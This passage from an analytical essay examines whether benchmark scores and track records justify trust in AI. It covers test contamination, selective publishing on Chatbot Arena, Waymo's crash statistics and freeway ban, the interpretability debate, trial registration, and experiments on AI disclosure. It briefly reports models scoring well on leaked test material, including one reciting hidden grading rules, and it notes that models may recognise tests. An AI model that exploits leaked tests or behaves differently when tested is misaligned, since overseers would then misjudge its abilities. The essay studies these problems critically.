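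The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, dropping it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 77.95 to 76.48.

The lower figure may be too low, because the method cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66 by assuming that it could not have solved any of the leaked problems by itself. Its real average could be anywhere between the two totals, so neither its first place nor its last place is established. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that the same overlap doesn't help every model equally, and that inflated scores need not change a ranking. A model that doesn't reproduce any test questions may still have seen them, so passing this check doesn't prove that its score is uncontaminated.

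Testers can also change a familiar task slightly and see whether the score holds. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that after such changes to 89 programming tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder. There was stronger evidence of leakage when the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions for a musical harmony task. It gave the exact range for each of four voices, which appeared in the hidden grading rules but not in the task.

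Test makers usually keep their questions secret so that models can't be trained on them. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the rest. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever holds them. The company that holds the questions for *Humanity's First Exam* has its own models in the ranking, although OpenAI's models took the top two places.

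A score can also mislead if the developer chooses which results to publish, even when every question is new and every answer is marked honestly. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, all of them truly 97% accurate, and tests each on a different set of 544 questions. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 98.1% on average. If the company publishes only that result, readers will overestimate the model's accuracy, even though the score is correct for that test.

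*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the expected score by about 100 points, enough to raise a model's win rate against an equally rated opponent from 50% to about 64%. Part of such a gain can be real, because some versions are better than others. A company could separate skill from luck by retesting the best version on new questions, but readers would still need to know how many versions it had tried.

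Unequal access to the site's data added to the problem. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. In one experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the site. The researchers recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit private testing.

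### A record from the road

A record of outcomes in actual use avoids some of these problems, because there is no set of answers for the system to memorise. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, probably has the largest such record for an AI system used where people could get hurt.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because 271 million miles are too few to show a statistically significant difference.

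These figures are only as reliable as the human crash rate they are compared with. Waymo calculates that rate from police records and mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. The weighting matters a great deal, as the injury-crash results for each city show.

| City | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
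|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's own rate is only a little lower in San Francisco than in Los Angeles. The reduction is much larger in San Francisco mainly because the human rate there is so much higher. A company that compared its cars in quiet suburbs with people driving in a busy city centre could make its cars look safer than human drivers even if they weren't.

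Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers never report to the police. Without that correction, its advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%, which is still large. When two people crash into each other, the police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Counting human crashes instead would make the human rate not much more than half as high, and Waymo would look worse than it is.

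The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and exhausted ones, and people in old cars. That is the right group for judging whether robotaxis have made these streets safer overall. A careful, sober passenger deciding whether to drive herself would want a different comparison, but nobody has good mileage figures for people like her. Waymo does cite a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general.

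Outside research partly confirms this. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. They had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, though in Austin, where they had driven few miles, their rate was 4% higher than the human one. The institute's researchers first had to remove duplicates and minor scrapes from the official crash reports, and judged that people would probably report only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes.

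Federal rules require driverless-car companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage, but the other companies don't publish theirs, so even the institute's check depends on a figure from the company. The institute counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo and ten for its rival Zoox. Without Zoox's mileage, no outsider can tell from those numbers which company's cars are safer. The transparency index found the same gap for AI models. Crashes are also unusually easy to count because it is clear whether an airbag has inflated, whereas someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot may never find out.

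### Why California barred the cars from freeways

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The department called the cars' freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions, and paused driverless freeway rides in its other cities too.

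The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The figure is sound, but it isn't evidence that the cars were safe on freeways. A count of injuries would also have missed these incidents, which endangered road workers but didn't injure them.

Regulators also had reason to worry about this failure in particular, because cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, while human drivers' mistakes vary. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over similar incidents and made changes, but its cars still drove into construction zones afterwards. A low average rate of harm offers little reassurance about a known fault that could recur across a whole fleet. To resume freeway rides, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency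 vehicles, which requires a targeted test rather than more miles on city streets.

Software updates also weaken the record. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so today's car may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo answers that safety researchers commonly pool different versions and that recent miles make up most of its total. Waymo is also right that splitting the record would leave too little data in each part. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so by the 3/n rule a new software version would need about 14 million miles without such a crash before the record alone showed that it was better than human drivers. Waymo's fleet could drive that far in weeks, but only after the release. The company therefore evaluates each new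 version beforehand, and the public has to rely on its account of those tests.

### What a score needs to come with

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged in January 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI tests were "only beginning to emerge". Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

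A developer can withhold the questions themselves, and for tests of dangerous skills it often should, as long as an independent auditor can see them. But a reader has little reason to treat a score as evidence for trust without the following information:

1. **The claim.** What the score is supposed to show, for which users and uses, and what the test leaves out.
2. **The tasks.** How many there were, where they came from and how the testers selected them.
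3. **The system.** The exact version, its prompts, tools and reasoning settings, and whether customers get the same one.
4. **The tries.** How many attempts the model had at each task, and whether the score reflects the average, the best or success every time.
5. **The grading.** Who or what marked the answers, how often the grader was wrong, and how refusals counted.
6. **The uncertainty.** The margin of error, the number of failures and trials, and separate results for groups or conditions that differ.
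7. **Contamination.** How the developer checked for leaked questions, what it found, and who has had access to the test.
8. **Unpublished results.** How many versions and tests the developer tried, including those that went badly.
9. **The standard.** Which scores would count for or against the claim, and whether the developer decided this before seeing the result, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state.
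10. **Test awareness.** Whether the testers looked for signs that the model recognised the test, and what they found.
11. **Exposure and comparison, for records of use.** How many uses or miles the record covers, under what conditions and with which versions, how anyone would have noticed a failure, and who or what the system is being compared with.
12. **The source.** Who ran the test or supplied the data, who paid, and whether anyone independent has repeated the work.

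## Whether proven reliability makes transparency unnecessary

A vendor could supply every item on that list for its scan reader, and independent trials could confirm the score. Some philosophers think a hospital would then have enough reason to believe the system's results, even if nobody could explain how it reaches them. Most of this debate is about interpretability rather than what a company should publish about itself, so an argument that defeats a demand for interpretability may not defeat a demand for developer transparency.

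### The case for relying on results

The argument usually starts with drugs. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version in 2019. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, takes up one of his examples, which is that doctors prescribe lithium although neither they nor researchers can explain why it works. The argument has four premises:

1. Doctors are right to use some treatments before anyone knows how they work, as they did with aspirin for most of a century.
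2. Evidence of outcomes justifies these treatments, and it is often firmer than theory. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.
3. An opaque AI system can have the same kind of evidence behind it.
4. Insisting on a system that people can understand may mean accepting a less accurate one, and patients pay for the difference.

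The fourth premise gives the argument its moral force. If an opaque scan reader finds 95% of tumours and an interpretable one finds 93%, choosing the second means missing 20 more tumours for every 1,000 patients who have one.

Regulating AI systems like drugs would also demand a lot of developers. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, so they would approve an AI system only for tasks on which someone had tested it. A well-known pneumonia model rated asthmatic patients as less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Critics of opaque models cite this as a case for interpretability, since people could see the odd rule and correct it. Defenders reply that the prediction was right for patients who got that care, and that the danger lay in using it to decide who needed that care, which was a different task.

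### Reliability without understanding

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) turned this intuition into a theory called computational reliabilism. The theory is about computer simulations, which run through more steps than any person could check. It draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, the next cup is likely to be good too, which isn't the case if a bad machine made it by luck.

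Researchers can draw on four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first comes from checking that the code solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements. The second is whether different models agree, and the third is how similar methods have succeeded or failed before. The fourth is expert judgement, though Durán and Formanek consider it weak by itself.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medical AI and added an argument against relying on explanations. If a second program highlights the parts of each image that the scan reader used, the radiologist needs a reason to trust those highlights, and the second program may be just as hard to inspect as the first. Evidence that the scan reader is reliable doesn't depend on explaining how it works.

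A system's reliability justifies believing its prediction about a patient's risk, but doctors don't have to do whatever it recommends, because the choice of treatment also depends on values. If an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, two doctors can accept the prediction and still treat the baby differently. One might give antibiotics at once, while the other might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

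Durán and Jongsma offer reliabilism as a substitute for transparency, yet in the same article they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) pointed out this conflict in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) call their theory "a genuine alternative to transparency" but do not explain their earlier statement.

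Durán (2025) has since argued, in *Beyond transparency*, that a high score is not enough to justify believing a system's output. He discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals, using about 1,850 identity photographs. It was about 95% accurate. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original accuracy reflected a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still thinks nobody is justified in believing its classifications, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, not on facial features. He asks for three types of evidence: technical performance, a sound connection to scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other people, such as attempts to replicate the results.

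A hospital that wanted to apply computational reliabilism would need to know how the vendor collected its data, which experts took part, what had failed before and whether anyone had repeated the tests. Durán and Formanek also say that a researcher who considers a checking procedure reliable must be able to say why. The theory thus lets the hospital do without an explanation of the model but makes information about the developer more important.

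### Whether understanding costs accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the fourth premise. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a three-rule model, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

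Complexity can also reduce accuracy in practice. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Rudin distrusts explanations that developers add after building a model. If an explanation matches the model's behaviour 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. In one of her examples, the areas highlighted to explain an image classifier's output look nearly the same whether the label is a Siberian husky or a flute. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. That would be a good reason for a hospital to use them, but it doesn't help a patient who needs to know what influenced the model's output in her own case.

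In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits her denial of a trade-off to most problems with noisy data in tables, such as predicting rearrest from age and criminal record, where nobody could predict every outcome. On such problems, many different models do about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites proofs that competitive simple models exist for this kind of data. Image and language tasks don't have the same uncertainty, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and Rudin accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate these tasks. Her reply is therefore strong against secret risk scores for bail or loans, but much weaker against models that read medical scans or frontier models.

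Rudin also considers banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. Her milder alternative would require a company that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This reporting rule is a transparency requirement, and a buyer could use it to see how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds.

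### Intellectual debt

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2019), in *Intellectual Debt*, compares machine learning to a Magic 8-Ball that seems to be consistently right. He worries about the "intellectual debt" that people accumulate when they keep accepting its answers without looking for a theory behind them. A theory helps people anticipate where the answers will stop working, and without one they may find out only when something fails. In one test, students changed a photograph of a cat in ways that people couldn't see, and Google's image classifier classified it as guacamole with complete confidence.

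Separate systems can also cause problems when they interact. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple pricing programs. One set its price just below its rival's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, until a textbook on flies was listed for more than $1.7 million. Both programs did what their owners wanted, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

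Defenders of performance metrics can reply that relying on unexplained answers is sometimes worthwhile, and that people can test combined systems too. Zittrain agrees with the first point and doesn't think anyone should refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown. He wants society to record where it relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which gaps matter most, and he suggests depositing hidden datasets and algorithms with academics once they are in wide public use. A developer could do both without making its model interpretable.

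### The duty to give reasons

Some people want reasons for a decision even if the system behind it is accurate. Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that when people can't avoid an institution, it owes them such reasons. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that helped identify poorly performing teachers for dismissal. It was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. According to Vredenburgh, people in this position need to be able to influence the rules, plan their conduct around them and contest mistakes.

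A high accuracy rate doesn't meet those needs. If a model judges 98% of 4,000 teachers correctly, it misjudges 80. The accuracy rate gives their employer a reason to use the model, but those 80 teachers know only that the model is usually right, which doesn't help them show that it misjudged them.

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that a treatment must fit the patient's values and that the patient must be able to see that it does. An AI system that ranks treatments by years of life gained may be perfectly reliable and still give bad advice to someone who cares more about avoiding pain. Chan would let doctors use opaque systems only for patients in desperate situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose results they can confirm for themselves.

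Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, hold that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes the argument that justice in healthcare requires good reasons for a decision and a chance to challenge it, which doctors can often provide without explaining how the tool works.

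That last argument suggests a reasonable compromise. Even if a school district cannot trace a model's calculation, it can tell a teacher what the model was supposed to measure, what data about her it used and how to get an error corrected.

### Which arguments apply to developers

Publishing how a company tested a model doesn't change the model's answers, so the fourth premise doesn't count against developer transparency. The regress that concerns Durán and Jongsma also doesn't arise in the same form, because an auditor can compare an incident log with the records behind it. Disclosure carries risks, mainly to trade secrets and security, but it doesn't require a hospital to accept more missed tumours.

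Several arguments for interpretability also support transparency from developers. Rudin counts models kept secret as a second kind of black box, and thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. She also notes that companies can profit from a model without being responsible for the quality of individual predictions. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them. This applies to developers to the extent that their choices govern people's lives, for example when they decide what a widely used chatbot will refuse to discuss.

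Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, connect the two debates. They propose explaining an algorithm as a product designed for a purpose, by disclosing its goal, how well it achieves that goal, and the supporting evidence. A developer could disclose all of this for a model whose inner workings nobody understands.

The duty to give reasons is a weaker argument for requiring transparency from AI developers. A teacher whose employer used a model in deciding to fire her needs information about her own case, which a system card doesn't contain. Her complaint supports obligations on the employer, and on the developer only where the employer can't answer her without the developer's help.

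### How far the drug analogy goes

People who take a drug without knowing its mechanism rely on both its success rate and the rules that make that rate believable. Researchers must generally register a trial in advance and state its primary outcome, the result by which they will judge the treatment. Drug makers must also report serious side effects to regulators after a drug goes on sale, which can reveal dangers too rare for the trials to detect.

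Registration matters because a trial can measure many things. Suppose researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes for a drug that does nothing. Under the usual standard of significance, the drug has about a 22% chance of appearing beneficial on at least one of them (1 − 0.975¹⁰). If the researchers can choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they can choose one that appears beneficial and publish the trial as a success.

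In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for signs of this in 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The trials all tested drugs or dietary supplements for treating or preventing cardiovascular disease.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
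| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found significant benefits on some other cardiovascular outcome. If they had been free to choose their outcome after seeing the results, they might have reported almost half of the later trials as successes.

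This is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't prove that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered in advance and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an advantage, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. The sample is small and leaves out trials run by industry alone. Kaplan and Irvin decline to draw a causal conclusion.

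Kaplan and Irvin did find evidence against some rival explanations. The use of placebos hardly changed, as the table shows, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support, which would normally favour positive results. Benefits also became rarer among trials of deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, going by the primary outcomes they list. This makes it less likely that the early trials did better because they set easier goals, such as lower blood pressure instead of fewer deaths. The low success rate isn't unusual for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviews 120 of them, and only 33 found a significant advantage for the treatment on the primary outcome.

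The drug analogy therefore supports using AI systems that nobody can explain, but not relying on a developer's published score alone. The equivalent for AI would be a public register where developers named the model version, the test and the passing score before running the test, and a duty to publish every registered result and report harms that occur in use. Without such a register, a developer can test many versions privately and publish the best result, as Meta was able to do on Chatbot Arena.

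Véliz and colleagues point out two further differences between aspirin and algorithms. Aspirin works the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, whereas people decide how an algorithm works and may build in judgements about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. A patient can reasonably ask who made those judgements.

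### Four hard cases

Some harms are too rare or severe to leave a useful track record. Until the first disaster, a model that could help someone build a weapon may have the same clean record as one that couldn't. Developers can test for warning signs, such as whether a model can guide a novice through part of building a weapon, and they can count near misses. But outsiders learn about near misses only if the developer records and discloses them. Interpretability would be most valuable for these harms, because researchers who could reliably detect a dangerous plan inside a model wouldn't have to wait for an accident, though explanations that are right 90% of the time would not be reliable enough.

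When a model is updated after testing, those who favour performance metrics can demand a new test of each version, although the hospital has to know that the version has changed. It is harder to deal with cases where the world changes and the model stays the same. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly gives more serious cancer diagnoses to people living near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep giving those diagnoses, and some patients will have needless surgery. Their good recoveries could even make the model look successful. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the mistake. But if doctors could see that the patient's postcode was affecting the diagnosis, someone who knew about the closure might catch the mistake sooner.

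AI systems have already caused trouble in hospitals when used under conditions unlike those of their tests. IBM's Watson for Oncology reportedly did well with cancer patients in the United States, but Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable" in the image, which identified the equipment and not the illness. Such a shortcut could work well until a hospital bought different machines. A hospital that ran a local trial before relying on the system would detect both problems without any explanation of the model. If the developer disclosed where it had tested the model, the hospital could judge how badly it needed the trial.

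The case for relying on performance alone is weakest when a person contests a single decision, though some errors can still be corrected without transparency. In the example of 4,000 teachers, an independent assessor could re-examine each contested case and correct many of the 80 mistakes without anyone explaining the original score. A fair appeal may matter more to a fired teacher than a technical explanation. But she would still need to know what the model was evaluating to bring the right evidence, and a teacher who kept her job would need to know it to improve. Neither better average performance nor a system card would give them that information.

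### A higher score or a fuller record

Suppose a hospital must choose between two AI systems that read scans. Developer A reports that its system finds 96% of tumours, and publishes nothing else. Developer B reports 92%, and also publishes its test methods, known failures and incident log. The systems cost the same and raise equally few false alarms. The hospital sees 1,000 patients with tumours each year.

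If both scores hold at this hospital, A's system will miss 40 tumours a year and B's will miss 80. Choosing B's system just to reward openness would mean 40 more missed tumours, and a patient whose tumour it missed could fairly object.

But the hospital has better grounds for believing B. It can read that B tested its system on similar patients and scanners, so it expects about 92%. It can't tell whether A used unusually easy scans or published only its best result. Suppose the hospital thinks that A's system will find 96% of its tumours if the test was sound and 82% if it wasn't. With p as the probability that the test was sound, the two systems are equally good when:

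96p + 82(1 − p) = 92, so p ≈ 0.71

The hospital should choose A only if it is more than about 71% confident in A's test. B's failure records could raise that threshold. If the records show that B often misses small tumours behind the heart, radiologists can check there themselves. If the radiologists catch 20 of the 80 missed tumours this way, B's effective detection rate is 94%, and the hospital would need to be about 86% confident in A's test.

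These numbers are illustrative, but a score with no description of the test probably doesn't deserve that much confidence, because scores are easily inflated. On this information alone, the hospital should prefer B. It shouldn't hold the incident log against B, since A may have had just as many incidents, or nobody may have looked for any.

A local test is the simplest thing that could reverse the answer. If A's system keeps its lead on a large set of the hospital's own past scans, which neither developer has seen, the hospital should choose A. An independent trial on similar patients could justify the same choice, as could a relevant weakness in B's own records, such as poor results on children if this is a children's hospital. A much larger gap would also favour A. If A's system would find 93% of tumours even on the pessimistic assumption, the hospital wouldn't need to know whether the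 test was sound, unless B's failure records helped radiologists close the gap.

A local test applies only to the version tested, so a hospital that chooses A should require the vendor by contract to announce updates and report failures found elsewhere. A large hospital may have the bargaining power to get this information privately. Small clinics and patients probably don't, so a legal duty to disclose would help them most.

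Nobody can run a local test for catastrophic risk. If A and B were frontier developers, a city couldn't test both models to see which one helped someone attack its water supply. A's higher score on ordinary tasks wouldn't show how good its safeguards were, and might even mean that its model could do more harm. The city would have to rely on B's kind of evidence and on whoever had checked it.

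## Whether disclosure raises trust

The hospital in that example read developer B's records and adjusted its confidence based on them. California's legislature expected the public to respond similarly when it predicted that access to information would increase trust in frontier AI. Experiments can test such a prediction, but most experiments on AI disclosure examine either notices that someone has used AI or explanations of a system's outputs. Results for one kind of disclosure often don't apply to another.

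### Notices that someone used AI

Disclosing AI use usually lowers trust in the person or firm that discloses it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Adding that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed it, didn't prevent the loss of trust. Participants who often used AI themselves reacted the same way.

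Disclosure here lowers trust in a person or a firm, not in the AI. A student could believe that the software grades well and still think less of a professor who leaves the grading to it. A later article by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the loss to doubts about legitimacy. Admitting to AI use suggests that the person isn't doing the job in the normal way, has put in less effort, and may be presenting work that doesn't reflect their own judgement. The results of a further experiment and a replication fitted this explanation.

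Trust fell further when someone else revealed a person's use of AI than when the person admitted it. But a person who hides it and is never caught loses no trust. Suppose, for illustration, that admitting AI use lowers trust in someone by 16% and being exposed lowers it by 32%. A person who cared only about being trusted would then admit it only if the chance of exposure was above one half. Schilke and Reimann similarly say in The Conversation's *Being honest about using AI* that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a disclosure rule if an employer enforces it strictly.

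The effects of labeling content seem narrower. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment in which a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people read a news article about a proposed policy. An AI label made readers think the article was less accurate and take less interest in the policy, but it didn't change their support for the policy or make them worry more about online misinformation.

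*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detailed notices about AI use reassure readers. The study recruited 40 people from around a research campus and analysed 34, leaving out six who hadn't noticed or read a notice in at least one session. AI had helped to write every article in the study. Participants first read four articles with no notice. In two further sessions, 16 of them saw a one-line notice on each article, and 18 saw a detailed one that described what the AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors.

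| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Spent a token to see the article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |

The drop in subscriptions is weaker evidence than it looks because the session without notices always came first. People may have become less willing to subscribe for some other reason, such as boredom. The comparison between the two kinds of notice is fairer, because the researchers assigned people to them at random, but the difference was only 14 subscriptions out of 32 decisions against 10 out of 36, which could easily be due to chance. Trust in articles fell only for lifestyle news and hardly changed for politics.

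The detailed notices also disclosed more than the short ones. For lightly edited articles, the short version referred only to "an extra layer to the editing process", while the long one listed content structuring, language refinement and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to this information rather than to the length. Still, 22 of the 34 said they preferred the detailed version, so people can want information that makes them trust an outlet less.

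Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, analysed 508,192 reviews on Steam, an online games shop that requires developers to disclose generative AI. Players recommended games with the AI label less often than games that use older, rule-based methods to generate their content, and many took AI use as a sign that the developer had invested little. But the labels weren't randomly assigned, and some of the labelled games may have been worse. Those that weren't free were also cheaper on average ($10.23 against $14.70). Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, cite research on advertising that found both positive and negative effects of disclosure.

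This evidence applies directly to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires labels, but much less to SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks. A professor who admits using AI gives students unwelcome news. OpenAI's safety framework can't cause the same surprise, because people already know the company works with AI.

### Explanations of outputs

Explanations are linked to slightly more trust than labels are. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.194 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.210). Explainability statistically accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.194 squared).

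An average like this can hide large effects in particular settings. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers rated their trust in an AI code reviewer at 3.99 out of 5 when it gave full explanations and 3.41 when it gave none. The experiment had only 34 participants, but each tried every version, so differences between people don't affect the comparison.

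René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) is the best-known warning against too much explanation. It describes a field experiment with about a hundred students in an online course. The students graded each other's work, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for biased or inaccurate graders. Some students saw only their final grade. Others also got a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third group saw the raw grades from their classmates and how the algorithm had changed them.

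Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, those who received the short explanation trusted the system more than those who received none. The gain disappeared when students also saw the raw grades. Students who got roughly the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. An explanation may therefore matter most when a result disappoints someone, which is also when they have most reason to look for a mistake. Students may have seen from the raw grades how much their classmates disagreed, in which case their lower trust was a reasonable response to a real weakness in the grading.

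People's trust in an AI system may depend more on seeing whether it is right than on seeing how it works. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports two online experiments, in which 800 and 711 people predicted the outcomes of speed dates before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Feedback on the actual outcomes raised trust more reliably than making the model interpretable. This supports the performance argument as a claim about what makes people trust AI, at least for a task where they quickly learn the right answer. Patients rarely get such feedback when an AI reads their scans, and nobody gets it on catastrophic risk.

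### Openness in government

Governments tried to win trust by publishing information long before AI companies did, and the results have been disappointing. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) ran similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea and found that transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust in government.

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen had Dutch participants read about a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud, each involving an algorithm. He varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the authority explained the decision. Explanations raised trust more than access did, and some of the benefit extended to the official who handled the case, but the effects weren't consistent across the two scenarios. Frontier AI frameworks are closer to access than to an explanation of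 a decision, so the result would be discouraging for disclosure laws if it carried over to companies.

Public registers are the usual way for a government to provide that access. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in it and found that departments use 86% of them internally. The entries describe what the tools do, but largely leave out how much discretion staff have, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain results. Someone refused by a department might learn that it used AI but not whether an official could overrule the software. The paper shows that a government can list hundreds of systems and still give people little to help them decide whether to trust any one of them. It didn't measure public trust, so it can't show whether the register raised it.

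### Ratings, seals and audits

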